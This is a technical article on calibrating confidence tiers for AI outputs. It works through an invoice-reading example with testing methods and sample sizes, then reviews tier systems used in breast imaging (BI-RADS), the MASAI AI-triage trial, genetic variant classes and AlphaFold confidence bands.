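*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. It also showed that, for any set of bins, the binned error can be 0 while the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, the model is too confident on half the outputs in each bin and not confident enough on the other half.

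They also found the effect in a real image classifier. They recalibrated it on 20,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection, chose the bins with 5,000 more, and measured the error on another 25,000. The measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, a common choice, and at least twice that with finer bins.

A tester can't solve this by adding more bins, because small bins are noisy. If a perfectly calibrated reader assigns 0.98 to every item and a tester puts 50 items in each bin, the accuracy observed in a bin will differ from 0.98 by about 1.5 percentage points on average, just by chance. Even with 1,000 items in a bin, the difference will typically be about 0.35 points, which is more than the 0.3-point gap in the invoice tier.

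In the extreme case, every item has its own bin. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose predictions are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. Each outcome is either 0 or 1, so every prediction differs from its outcome by at least 1/3, however many predictions the tester collects. Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimate that subtracts the expected noise. The number of cases it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number needed for the usual estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins.

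### Looking inside a tier

The Brier score offers another way to see what a tier conceals. Forecasters traditionally split it into three parts: reliability (how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies), resolution (how much the frequencies differ between bins) and the uncertainty of the outcome itself. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that these parts don't add up to the full score when a bin contains different probabilities. Two more terms are necessary:

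Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − 2 × within-bin covariance

The variance term measures how much stated confidence varies within a bin. The covariance term is positive if items with higher confidence in the bin are right more often, and negative if they are right less often.

In the invoice tier the covariance is only −0.00018, but the negative sign suggests that the reader ranks the items in this tier the wrong way round. Replacing every score in the tier with the average of 0.983 would slightly improve the Brier score, from 0.0200 to 0.0196. In the earlier example of calibrated items at 0.99 and 0.92, the covariance is positive, and merging the items makes the score worse. A designer who keeps the raw scores can therefore find out whether a tier is discarding useful or misleading detail.

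Stephenson and colleagues tried this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With only a few bins, the three traditional parts added up to a score as much as 25% worse than the true one. Users lose this much skill when they receive categories instead of the original probabilities.

### Groups that share a score

Finer bins expose the problem with handwritten invoices only because the reader scores them differently. If it scored both kinds of invoice at 0.98, no set of bins could separate them. The table shows this case and another where the mix of invoices changes.

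| What goes wrong | Printed: stated and actual | Handwritten: stated and actual | Handwritten share | Whole tier: stated and actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors cancel within the tier | 98% and 99.5% | 99.5% and 92% | 20% | 98.3% and 98.0% |
| Groups share a score but differ in accuracy | 98% and 99.5% | 98% and 92% | 20% | 98.0% and 98.0% |
| The mix of inputs changes | 98% and 99.5% | 99.5% and 92% | 50% | 98.75% and 95.75% |

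The score in the second row is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 98% of the items given 98% are right. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies the loss that remains in such cases, called grouping loss. Its example is a calibrated cancer test that assigns a 60% risk to a group of patients. The group may include one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

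Grouping loss can be expensive even when it makes up little of a standard score. In the second row, it accounts for 0.0009 of a Brier score of 0.0196, or less than 5%, but the firm could cut its costs from 4,000 to 1,920 by checking the handwritten items.

Recalibration can't remove grouping loss, because items that start with the same score end with the same score. It can even turn cancelling errors into grouping loss. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, fits the best step function that never decreases as the original score rises. In the first row of the table, accuracy falls as the score rises, so the method would merge the two groups and give both a score of 0.98. The calibration error would disappear, but handwritten invoices would be as unreliable as before. The firm has to treat the two kinds of invoice separately, as described earlier.

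That is easy when the firm already suspects handwriting. To find groups nobody has thought of, Perez-Lebel and colleagues randomly split outputs with similar scores into two halves. They train a small decision tree on one half to find features that separate right outputs from wrong ones, then measure the accuracy of each branch on the other half. An invoice firm could give the tree each invoice's scan quality, language, supplier and length. The method gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss, so it can show that a problem exists but can't rule one out.

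Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs, but most of the classifiers, even after recalibration, had a substantial amount on 30,000 unusual pictures of the same kinds of object, such as paintings, toys and tattoos. They also tested a text model that sorted questions by topic, and detected grouping loss on five topics it hadn't trained on but not on the five it had. These models are several years old, but the results suggest that a firm should check its least familiar inputs most closely, such as invoices from new suppliers.

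### A change in the mix of inputs

A tier's accuracy also depends on which items the firm feeds the model. If handwritten invoices grow from a fifth of the "use" tier to half, the tier's accuracy falls from 98% to 95.75%, even though the model hasn't changed. Its average stated confidence rises from 98.3% to 98.75%, and its share of all items stays the same because both kinds of invoice were already in it. Someone who watches only the invoice reader's output will see nothing wrong.

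Once handwritten invoices make up about 23% of the tier, its accuracy drops below the 97.8% cut-off, and checking every output becomes cheaper than using them all unchecked.

The firm can predict this fall if it has test results for each kind of invoice. It gives each handwritten item in the old test a weight of 2.5 (50% divided by 20%) and each printed one a weight of 0.625 (50% divided by 80%). The weighted accuracy is 95.75%. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that this kind of reweighting gives reliable estimates for each tier if the change in the mix is known and accuracy on each kind of input has stayed the same. So reweighting wouldn't help if the handwriting became harder to read.

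### Why tiers are easier to verify than exact scores

Despite these problems, there is a strong argument for tiers: a firm can verify the calibration of a few tiers from a sample, whatever its invoices look like, but needs further assumptions to verify a continuous score.

If the reader gives each item its own score, such as 0.98137, the firm will see each score only once. One right or wrong reading can't show whether readings at 0.98137 are right 98% of the time. Results for similar scores help only if accuracy changes gradually with the score. If accuracy can jump, the reader's average accuracy could match its average score over every small range, even if its accuracy doesn't match the score at any individual value.

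Gupta and colleagues proved that even unlimited test data doesn't solve this problem for popular recalibration methods such as Platt scaling and temperature scaling. (Dividing GPT-4o's raw scores by 4.1 is temperature scaling.) These methods turn each old score into a different new one along a smooth curve, and no method of this type can guarantee calibration for every possible set of data. Sorting the scores into a fixed number of bins and reporting each bin's measured accuracy can guarantee calibration. The estimates approach the true values at a known rate, as long as the test items and later items come from the same source. Similarly, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that expected calibration error is testable only when the scores take a limited set of values.

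Bairaktari and colleagues show that no measure of calibration can both protect users who act on exact probabilities and be estimated from a sample. A measure can protect users and be estimated if they round the probabilities before acting, which they can do without knowing anything about the model. In a simple version of this approach, the best number of levels grows with the cube root of the number of test cases. Ignoring constants, that means about 10 levels for 1,000 cases and 30 for 27,000.

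An AI vendor can promise in a contract that at least 97.8% of items in the "use" tier will be right, and the customer can test that on a sample. The customer could not enforce a promise that every score is exactly right.

The argument supports a limited number of levels, though not necessarily three. A score from 0 to 20 has only 21 values, so the firm can test it if it has enough cases at each one. The assumption needed to test a continuous score is often reasonable, too. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) proposes a test that uses no bins. The test sorts the items by score, subtracts each score from its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), multiplies each difference by the next item's, and averages the products. If the scores are calibrated, the products average zero. If the model is overconfident over some range, the differences there are negative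 on average, so multiplying neighbouring differences pushes the average product above zero.

On average, the test's estimate of the squared calibration error is never too high, and it is close to the true value as long as the miscalibration doesn't swing up and down too often across the scale. Chatterjee and Barber consider this a mild assumption because standard classifiers tend to produce smooth results. But the test compares items only by score, so it can't detect grouping loss.

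The more serious limit on the argument for tiers is that a tier is a weaker claim about accuracy than a score. The "use" tier in the first example meets its stated accuracy of 97.8% overall, even though 8% of its handwritten readings are wrong. The firm can also test the printed and handwritten items in that tier separately. Dividing a few tiers by a few known types of input therefore keeps most of the advantage of tiers, although each extra group needs its own sample.

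### How many cases a test needs

The simplest test is to check whether a sample contains any errors. The earlier figure of about 135 error-free items for the 97.8% cut-off, at 95% confidence, comes from this test. If a tier's true accuracy is 97.8%, the chance that 135 sampled items are all correct is 0.978^135, or about 5%. At 4 euros a check, the test costs 540 euros. For invoices where an error costs 2,000 euros, the cut-off is about 99.8%, and the firm needs about 1,480 error-free items, which cost roughly 5,900 euros to check.

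Good tiers often fail this test. A tier that is right 99% of the time has about a 26% chance of having no errors in 135 items. The firm can allow for errors by checking more items, provided it sets the number in advance. It needs 214 items if it allows one error and 285 if it allows two.

The same calculation gives a range for the accuracy of any tier or group, whatever the number of errors. The table shows these ranges for the first example, calculated with a standard method, the Clopper–Pearson interval.

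| Items in the "use" tier | Checked | Wrong | Accuracy | 95% interval | Against the 97.8% cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 98.0% | 96.9% to 98.8% | Unclear |
| Printed | 800 | 4 | 99.5% | 98.7% to 99.9% | Above |
| Handwritten | 200 | 16 | 92.0% | 87.3% to 95.4% | Below |

A thousand checked items aren't enough to tell whether the whole tier meets the 97.8% cut-off. If the same items are split by type, they are enough to tell whether each of the two groups meets it, because each group's accuracy is further from the cut-off than the whole tier's is.

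*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) turns this method into a rule, called certified deferral, for deciding when a model may answer without a person. The procedure uses 200 questions with known answers. For each possible confidence cut-off, it counts the errors among the answers above the cut-off and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. It then selects the lowest cut-off whose bound is within the chosen maximum acceptable error rate. If no cut-off qualifies, the model passes every question to a person.

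Trying many cut-offs on the same questions makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so Shen divides the allowed 5% risk of a false pass among the cut-offs. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.25%. An invoice firm that tested 20 cut-offs this way would need 270 error-free items above the chosen cut-off, instead of the 135 needed when testing only one.

Shen tested 11 small open models on school science questions and on questions about common misconceptions, which gave 22 combinations. With an error budget of 20%, only three got a certificate. The best was Qwen2.5-14B on science, which could answer 99.8% of new questions itself and got 8.1% of those wrong. With a budget of 10%, none got a certificate, partly because the sample was small. An error rate of 8% in 200 questions is 16 errors, which has a 95% upper limit of about 12% even before the correction for multiple cut-offs.

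The results also include a real case of good calibration with almost no discrimination. After recalibration, the smallest Qwen model had an expected calibration error of 0.022 on the science questions, but it answered only a third of them correctly, and its discrimination score was 52%.

When Shen chose cut-offs on the science questions and applied them to the misconceptions, all five models exceeded the 20% budget by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Recalibrating for each task almost fixed this for one model but hardly helped another. These models are all much weaker than current frontier models, which should pass more easily, but a given claim requires the same number of error-free cases however strong the model is.

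*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) adapts confidence thresholds to long answers. The system splits an answer into separate claims and makes the doubtful ones less specific instead of removing them. It might replace an exact date of birth with a month or a year. The paper also provides a procedure for choosing the threshold so that the error rate stays below a target with high probability.

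### Testing only the errors that change actions

A firm doesn't need to correct every calibration error, because some have no effect on what anyone does. If the reader assigns 0.50 to items that are right 60% of the time, the clerk should check them either way. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard that allows for this, called decision calibration. A model meets it if users can correctly work out in advance their average loss from acting on its predictions.

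A single firm that knows its costs needs only one comparison per tier, between average stated confidence and accuracy. The invoice reader nearly passes this test. Its stated confidence of 0.983 in the "use" tier implies 17 errors costing 3,400, but the actual cost is 4,000.

But the vendor may have other customers with different costs and therefore different cut-offs. If an error costs 420 euros, the cut-off is 0.99. That customer would check the 800 printed items, which the reader rates at 0.98, and use the 200 handwritten ones unchecked, because it rates them at 0.995. This would cost 10,000 euros in total, compared with 2,800 for checking only the handwritten items and 4,400 for checking everything. A vendor that serves many customers therefore has to test every cut-off they might use.

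Zhao and colleagues show that ordinary calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for all users who must either accept an answer or say "I don't know", whatever their loss from saying so. They also show that for a user with K possible actions and fixed losses, a decision-calibrated model can be reduced to at most K fully calibrated confidence levels without changing any decision. This resembles the earlier argument that a person facing a single decision needs no more tiers than actions.

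They tried their method on a model that sorts pictures of skin lesions into seven conditions, with a hospital deciding whether to treat. Before recalibration, the hospital's actual losses were generally much higher than the model's probabilities implied. Afterwards the two nearly matched. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) found that, for users with only two actions, meeting the standard can take an impractical amount of computing when there are many possible outcomes. An invoice reading has just two outcomes, right or wrong, so the difficulty doesn't arise.

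Rossellini and colleagues propose a related measure for continuous scores, cutoff calibration error. It is the largest net error over any range of scores, counted as a share of all items. For the invoice tier it is 0.015, because the handwritten items make up 20% of the total and are off by 0.075. The measure needs no assumption about smoothness, but the guarantee on its accuracy is so loose that being sure of the value to within 0.01 would take about five million cases.

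A low value means that users couldn't do much better with another rule, as long as that rule never treats a higher score with more caution than a lower one. Rossellini and colleagues point out that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. The restriction is usually fair, but it excludes the best policy in the first invoice example, which is to use the items at 0.98 and check those at 0.995.

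Decision calibration has a similar limitation. It covers only decision rules based on the model's prediction, so it can't show that handwritten invoices need a different policy from printed ones with the same score. Zhao and colleagues also warn that their guarantee applies to averages over many cases, not to individual decisions. A hospital couldn't use it to promise any one patient a good result.

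### A test plan for the invoice firm

The firm should log each item's raw score, along with its tier, invoice type, supplier, and model and prompt versions. If it keeps only the tier, it can't try finer bins or look for a negative covariance.

The firm also needs to check a random sample of items from each tier, including items that clerks would normally leave alone. Clerks find errors in the "check" tier as part of their work, but an error in the "use" tier is found only if someone notices a wrong payment. Whoever checks the sample should enter the correct value from the invoice without seeing the reader's answer, which could influence them. The firm should set its cut-offs on one batch of items and test them on another.

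The test set can be faulty. Shen found that in the version of the misconceptions test used for the study, the right answer came first in all 817 questions. A model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%, so Shen shuffled the options before testing any model.

For each tier and each important subgroup within it, the firm should report the number of items checked, the number wrong and the interval for accuracy. It should choose the subgroups before looking at the results and sample enough items from each. A random sample of 135 items from the "use" tier would include only about 27 handwritten ones. If the accuracy on handwritten items were 92%, all 27 would still have about a 10% chance of being right. With many subgroups, one or two will look bad by chance, so the firm should retest a suspicious group on new items before drawing a conclusion.

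Items just above a cut-off are worth testing separately, because very reliable items elsewhere in the tier can hide their lower accuracy. Suppose 900 items in the "use" tier are right 99.5% of the time, and the 100 with the lowest scores are right 96% of the time. The tier as a whole is 99.15% accurate and easily passes. But using each of those 100 items costs 8 euros on average, while checking it would cost 4.80. Raising the cut-off so that those 100 items are checked would save 320 euros.

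If a subgroup clearly fails, as the handwritten invoices do here, the firm can send it to "check" straight away and work out a separate cut-off once it has more data.

The firm should repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model or someone rewrites the prompt, replaces the scanners or adds a large group of suppliers. Between tests, it can track the share of each type of invoice without checking any readings. In the example, a rise in handwritten invoices from 20% to 23% of the "use" tier would be reason enough to act.

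Routine monitoring needs wider intervals than a single test. If the firm runs a test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Gupta and colleagues give intervals that remain valid however often the firm looks at the results. For one of three tiers, with 1,000 items checked and about 2% wrong, their interval is roughly plus or minus 7 percentage points, compared with 3 points under their method for a single test. Both are wider than the interval in the table above. A firm that wants to detect a drop from 98% to 96% by continuous monitoring will need to check many thousands of items. Most firms would therefore do better to schedule a few large tests and watch the mix of invoices in between.

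## Tier systems in use in medicine and biology

Some tier systems have been in use long enough for researchers to compare them with what later proved true. Breast radiologists have sorted their findings into numbered categories since the early 1990s, and genetics laboratories have shared a set of five classes since 2015. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, an AI system's risk tiers determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Biologists use a public database of more than 200 million predicted protein structures, with each part of a structure coloured by confidence.

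### Breast imaging categories

Kaplan and Aydemir (2026) recount in *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?* that by the late 1980s mammography reports were often vague and varied from one institution to the next. In 1992 the American College of Radiology published the first version of BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. A 1999 regulation requires every mammography report in the United States to include a BI-RADS category.

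| Category | Chance of cancer | Usual action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 (negative, benign) | Essentially none | Routine screening |
| 3 (probably benign) | Up to 2% | Another scan after a short interval |
| 4A (low suspicion) | Over 2% to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B (moderate suspicion) | Over 10% to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C (high suspicion) | Over 50% to under 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) | 95% or more | Biopsy |

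Category 0 means that the radiologist needs more images, and category 6 that a biopsy has already found cancer.

Radiologists can estimate these percentages by matching what they see to standard descriptions, many of which have known cancer rates from past biopsies. Calcium deposits in fine lines or branches, for example, turn out to be cancer in about 50–70% of cases and belong in 4C. Three less alarming patterns turn out to be cancer in about 7–29% of cases and belong in 4B. This works much like the invoice firm's table of measured accuracy for each confidence mark.

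Category 4 was a single tier until 2003. *Rethinking Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) 4* attributes the split to the wide range the category covered, from a 2% to a 95% chance of cancer. The narrower tiers all lead to the same first action, a biopsy, but they help the doctor decide what to do after a benign result. Suppose a biopsy misses 3% of cancers and gives no false alarms. After a benign result, a woman whose chance of cancer was 5% still has a chance of about 0.2%. If it was 75%, she still has a chance of about 8%, four times the level at which radiologists recommend a first biopsy. Her doctor should therefore consider a second biopsy, and an undivided category 4 would not have shown the need for one.

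Researchers have often compared the three subcategories with biopsy results. *Prediction for Breast Cancer in BI-RADS Category 4 Lesion Categorized by Age and Breast Composition* covers a hospital in Thailand, and *Are we ready to stratify BI-RADS 4 lesions observed on magnetic resonance imaging?* covers lesions seen on MRI. *MRI for the assessment of malignancy in BI-RADS 4 mammographic microcalcifications* covers tiny calcium deposits. The smallest of the four studies is *Correlation Between BI-RADS 4 Subcategories and Histopathological Outcomes in Mexican Women*. The table gives the share of lesions that were cancer.

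| Lesions | 4A (stated: over 2% to 10%) | 4B (over 10% to 50%) | 4C (over 50% to under 95%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 769 at a Thai hospital | 4.1% | 29.8% | 76.7% |
| 419 seen on MRI | 14.2% | 41.2% | 77.2% |
| 248 with microcalcifications | 18.3% | 41.7% | 95.2% |
| 100 in Mexican women | 17.5% | 70.0% | 86.7% |

In every study the cancer rate rises from 4A to 4C, so the categories rank lesions well. The stated ranges are less dependable, since only seven of the 12 rates fall inside them and the 4A rate exceeds its 10% limit in three of the four studies. Chance may explain part of this, because the Mexican 4A rate is based on seven cancers in 40 lesions and has a 95% interval from about 7% to 33%. For microcalcifications, though, the whole 4A interval (11.9% to 26.1%) lies above 10%. The extra cancers in 4A do no harm as long as every 4A lesion gets a biopsy, but a doctor who relied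 on the stated range to put off biopsies would delay more diagnoses than expected.

The Thai figures also show that cancer risk can vary widely within a tier, even when the tier's average is in range. In category 4B, one of 15 lesions in women aged 35 or under was cancer, compared with 19 of 37 in women over 60. In 4A, none of the 144 lesions in the younger group was cancer, so some of those women might have done as well with a follow-up scan.

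Category 3 also has some support. *Impact of Imaging Biomarkers and AI on Breast Cancer Management* cites a study in which 1.86% of category 3 findings turned out to be cancer within two years, just inside the 2% limit. The treatment threshold formula gives a 2% cut-off if delaying a cancer diagnosis does 49 times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy. That ratio is plausible, but cut-offs of 2%, 10%, 50% and 95% look more like they were agreed by a committee than calculated.

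After two decades of use, the 2013 edition of BI-RADS separated the categories, which report likelihood, from the recommended actions. A radiologist can now classify a cyst as benign and still recommend draining it because it hurts. The invoice reader can make the same separation for large payments. The 2013 edition also switched the breast density labels to letters. They had been numbered 1 to 4 and defined by percentages. According to Kaplan and Aydemir, people confused the percentages with the assessment categories, and radiologists' visual estimates disagreed with software measurements.

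The latest edition, the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual*, appeared in November 2025. The college's summary lists general changes to categories 0 and 6, mostly of wording. Kaplan and Aydemir report that practices now include the follow-up of category 3 findings in their basic audit. Auditing has long been part of the system, and the 1998 edition launched a national database to which practices could send their results for comparison, according to *Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS®)*, a history of the editions.

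### AI triage in the MASAI trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need a second reader. The researchers randomly assigned women either to standard double reading or to a procedure that used Transpara, a commercial AI system that gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.

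*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports how the first 39,996 women in the AI group were divided.

| AI risk score | Share of examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found per 1,000 examinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 (low) | 76.2% | One | 0.2 |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | 15.9% | One | 4.7 |
| 10 (high) | 7.2% | Two | 72.3 |
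| 9.8 and above (extra high, part of the high group) | 1.2% | Two | 277.6 |

The radiologists saw the score as well as the tier. For scores of 8 and above, they could turn on marks that showed suspicious areas after reading the images without the marks. They had instructions to recall every woman in the extra-high group for more tests, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The cut-offs were based on workload rather than on a probability of cancer. The vendor set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but only 7.2% of the Swedish examinations scored 10. The trial team used scores from the local screening population to choose the 9.8 cut-off, aiming to select the top 1% of examinations, and it selected 1.2%. A designer who wants a tier to hold a given share of cases should therefore set its cut-off using local data.

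A single cut-off at 10 made sense because, by a rough calculation, a second reading is far more likely to find an extra cancer at that score than at lower ones. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. If those extra cancers are spread across the scores in the same way as the others, a second radiologist would find one in every 190 or so examinations with a score of 10, but would have to read more than 10,000 with lower scores to find one. At 50 examinations an hour, finding each extra cancer would take about four hours at a score of 10 and more than 200 hours at lower scores.

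*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the whole trial. Radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 among 52,872 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). They did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765).

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), but the difference could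 easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The firmer conclusion is that the AI procedure was not much worse, because 18% is below the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference.

The tiers explain the saved work but probably not the extra cancers detected. Removing the second reader from nine in ten examinations can't by itself reveal more tumours, so the gain must come from the marks on the images, the visible scores or how radiologists responded to them. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping they would be more willing to recall high-risk women and less willing to recall low-risk women. The trial had no group that used the tiers alone, so it can't separate these effects.

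The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high group, despite the instruction for that tier. In the first analysis, 72% of the women they recalled from that group had cancer.

The contents of a tier also change when the vendor updates the model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares the version used in the MASAI trial with a newer one on Norwegian data. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. This was an improvement, but a score of 10 no longer means quite what it did in the trial.

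All the readings took place at one site, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the three reports measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm). Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to adopt AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

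### Genetic variant classes

When a genetic test finds a variant (a difference in the DNA) in a gene linked to a disease, the laboratory has to judge whether the variant causes the disease. Since 2015, laboratories have used five classes defined by the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. "Likely" means more than 90% certainty in either direction, so the uncertain class covers variants with a 10% to 90% probability of causing the disease.

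Doctors generally act on the two pathogenic classes, for example by offering extra scans or preventive surgery. The standard advises them not to base clinical decisions on an uncertain variant.

The classes began as rules for combining evidence, such as "one strong and two moderate items". In 2020 Sean Tavtigian and colleagues showed that these rules are nearly equivalent to adding points. A supporting item is worth 1 point, a moderate one 2, a strong one 4 and a very strong one 8, with negative points for evidence that the variant is harmless. Each point roughly doubles the odds that the variant causes disease, and three points multiply them by nine. A variant that starts at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) therefore reaches 50% with 3 points and 90% with 6. Totals from 0 to 5 count as uncertain, so that class covers probabilities from 10% to 81%.

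*Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* tested the classes using ClinVar, a public database where laboratories share their classifications. Laboratories submitted 571,850 classifications between January 2016 and July 2019, and 48% were "uncertain significance". By then, the laboratories had revised only 0.95% of the uncertain ones, about three-quarters of them towards benign.

Laboratories had revised 796 "likely pathogenic" classifications. They raised 625 to pathogenic, lowered 165 to uncertain and moved six to one of the benign classes. Excluding those now classed as uncertain, 99% of the revised variants were pathogenic, which suggests that a "likely pathogenic" classification is right more than 90% of the time. But the 796 are only 2.2% of the class, and they aren't a random sample, because laboratories usually revisit a variant when new evidence has appeared.

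For patients, an uncertain result tends to stay uncertain. *A multicenter study of clinical impact of variant of uncertain significance reclassification* followed 2,715 people with uncertain variants in genes linked to breast, ovarian and colorectal cancer. Between 2013 and 2019, 8.1% of them had a variant reclassified, with rates from about 5% to 20% depending on where they received care. Of the reclassified variants, 11.3% led to a finding that doctors could act on, so very roughly one person in a hundred got a useful answer. Black patients were overrepresented among those with a reclassification (19.0%, compared with 13.6% of the sample), and Asian patients were underrepresented (3.5%, compared with 6.3%).

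The "uncertain significance" class covers such a wide range of probabilities that it is harder to manage patients during the wait. An 81% chance that a variant causes disease might well justify a yearly scan, though perhaps not the removal of healthy ovaries. A 10% chance might justify neither. A doctor who sees only the class name can't tell these cases apart, and may do too much for one patient and too little for another.

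Some laboratories already divide variants of uncertain significance (VUS) into low, middle and high subclasses. *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS by evidence level* compares four of these laboratories. None of their "low" variants were later reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic for a single-gene disease. The paper suggests that laboratories could move such variants to a supplement or leave them out of reports. Baylor Genetics already leaves them out of its hereditary cancer panels unless the doctor asks for them.

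A smaller study found an exception. *Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance* applied updated rules to 72 uncertain variants in the gene behind Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder that can damage the heart and aorta. Under those rules, 25 of 32 "high" variants, 15 of 25 "middle" ones and one of ten "low" ones were reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Both studies support the ranking of the subclasses, but a rule that hides every "low" variant is safer for some genes than for others. The four laboratories also defined their subclasses differently, so "high" on one report may not match "high" on another. The professional bodies have been working on a new, points-based version of the standard, which would give laboratories a common basis for dividing the class.

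### AlphaFold's confidence bands

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It also gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The database that publishes the predictions groups these scores into four colour-coded bands, with guidance on how far to rely on each.

| Score | Band | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
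| 90 and above | Very high (dark blue) | Suitable for detailed work, such as studying where a drug binds |
| 70 to 90 | High (cyan) | The path of the chain is generally right |
| 50 to 70 | Low (yellow) | Treat with caution |
| Below 50 | Very low (orange) | Don't interpret the shape |

The score estimates how well the predicted distances between nearby atoms would match those in an experimentally determined structure, not the probability that the prediction is correct. The match is the average of four shares, which are the shares of distances that are right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If those shares are 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, the true score is 82.5. Predicted scores of 82.5 are therefore well calibrated if the parts of proteins that receive them have a true score of 82.5 on average, even if none of those parts is exactly right.

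*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* compares predicted and true scores for about 2.8 million amino acids in 10,215 recently determined protein chains that AlphaFold hadn't trained on, and describes the predicted scores as well calibrated. That supports the bands on average. However, the test covers only proteins with experimentally determined structures, and most proteins in the database don't have one. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues later compared predictions directly with experimental data and found that even some parts with very high confidence were wrong in detail.

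The colours describe only local accuracy, so readers can easily infer too much from them. According to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, users should apply the score within a single domain, a section of the protein that folds as a unit. Two domains can both be dark blue and still be wrongly positioned relative to each other.

Some users also describe the bands more generously than the database does. *In Vitro Anticancer Activity and Integrated Multi-Target Computational Analysis of Ylang-Ylang Essential Oil*, a 2026 laboratory study, calls scores from 70 to 90 "highly reliable for molecular docking". The database recommends scores above 90 for this kind of work, which involves calculating how a molecule fits into a binding site. The error did not affect the study's own docking, which used experimental structures. This is a single example, and nobody appears to have counted how often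 biologists misread the bands.

A low AlphaFold score can mean that the model failed to find the shape or that this part of the protein has no fixed shape. *Reliable protein–protein docking with AlphaFold, Rosetta, and replica exchange* uses the scores to predict which parts of a protein will move when it binds to another. Researchers could do this because AlphaFold publishes a score for every amino acid. An instruction such as "don't interpret the shape" would have been correct but would have hidden the information needed for this prediction.

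The cut-offs are conventions. *Cracking AlphaFold2*, a paper on teaching, calls them "community" thresholds, and *Fold or flop* says they exist "for simplicity". Their origin matters less than in medicine, because a biologist who needs a stricter cut-off can filter by the score.

### Where the cut-offs came from and what the middle tiers did

| System | Basis of the cut-offs | Tier that grew too wide | Number available with the tier |
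| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BI-RADS | Agreed percentages | Category 4, split in 2003 | Only a range |
| MASAI | Share of examinations | None | Yes, the risk score |
| Genetic variants | Agreed percentages | Uncertain significance, split by some laboratories | Usually not |
| AlphaFold | Round scores | None | Yes, for every amino acid |

None of these cut-offs appears to be based on a calculation of how much harm each kind of error does. The MASAI cut-off comes closest, because the researchers chose it to save radiologists' time where a second reading would find the least. In genetics, acting only when a variant is more than 90% likely to be dangerous makes sense if treating a harmless variant does nine times as much harm as failing to treat a dangerous one. That may be about right for removing an organ, but the same cut-off applies to an extra scan, for which it is far too strict.

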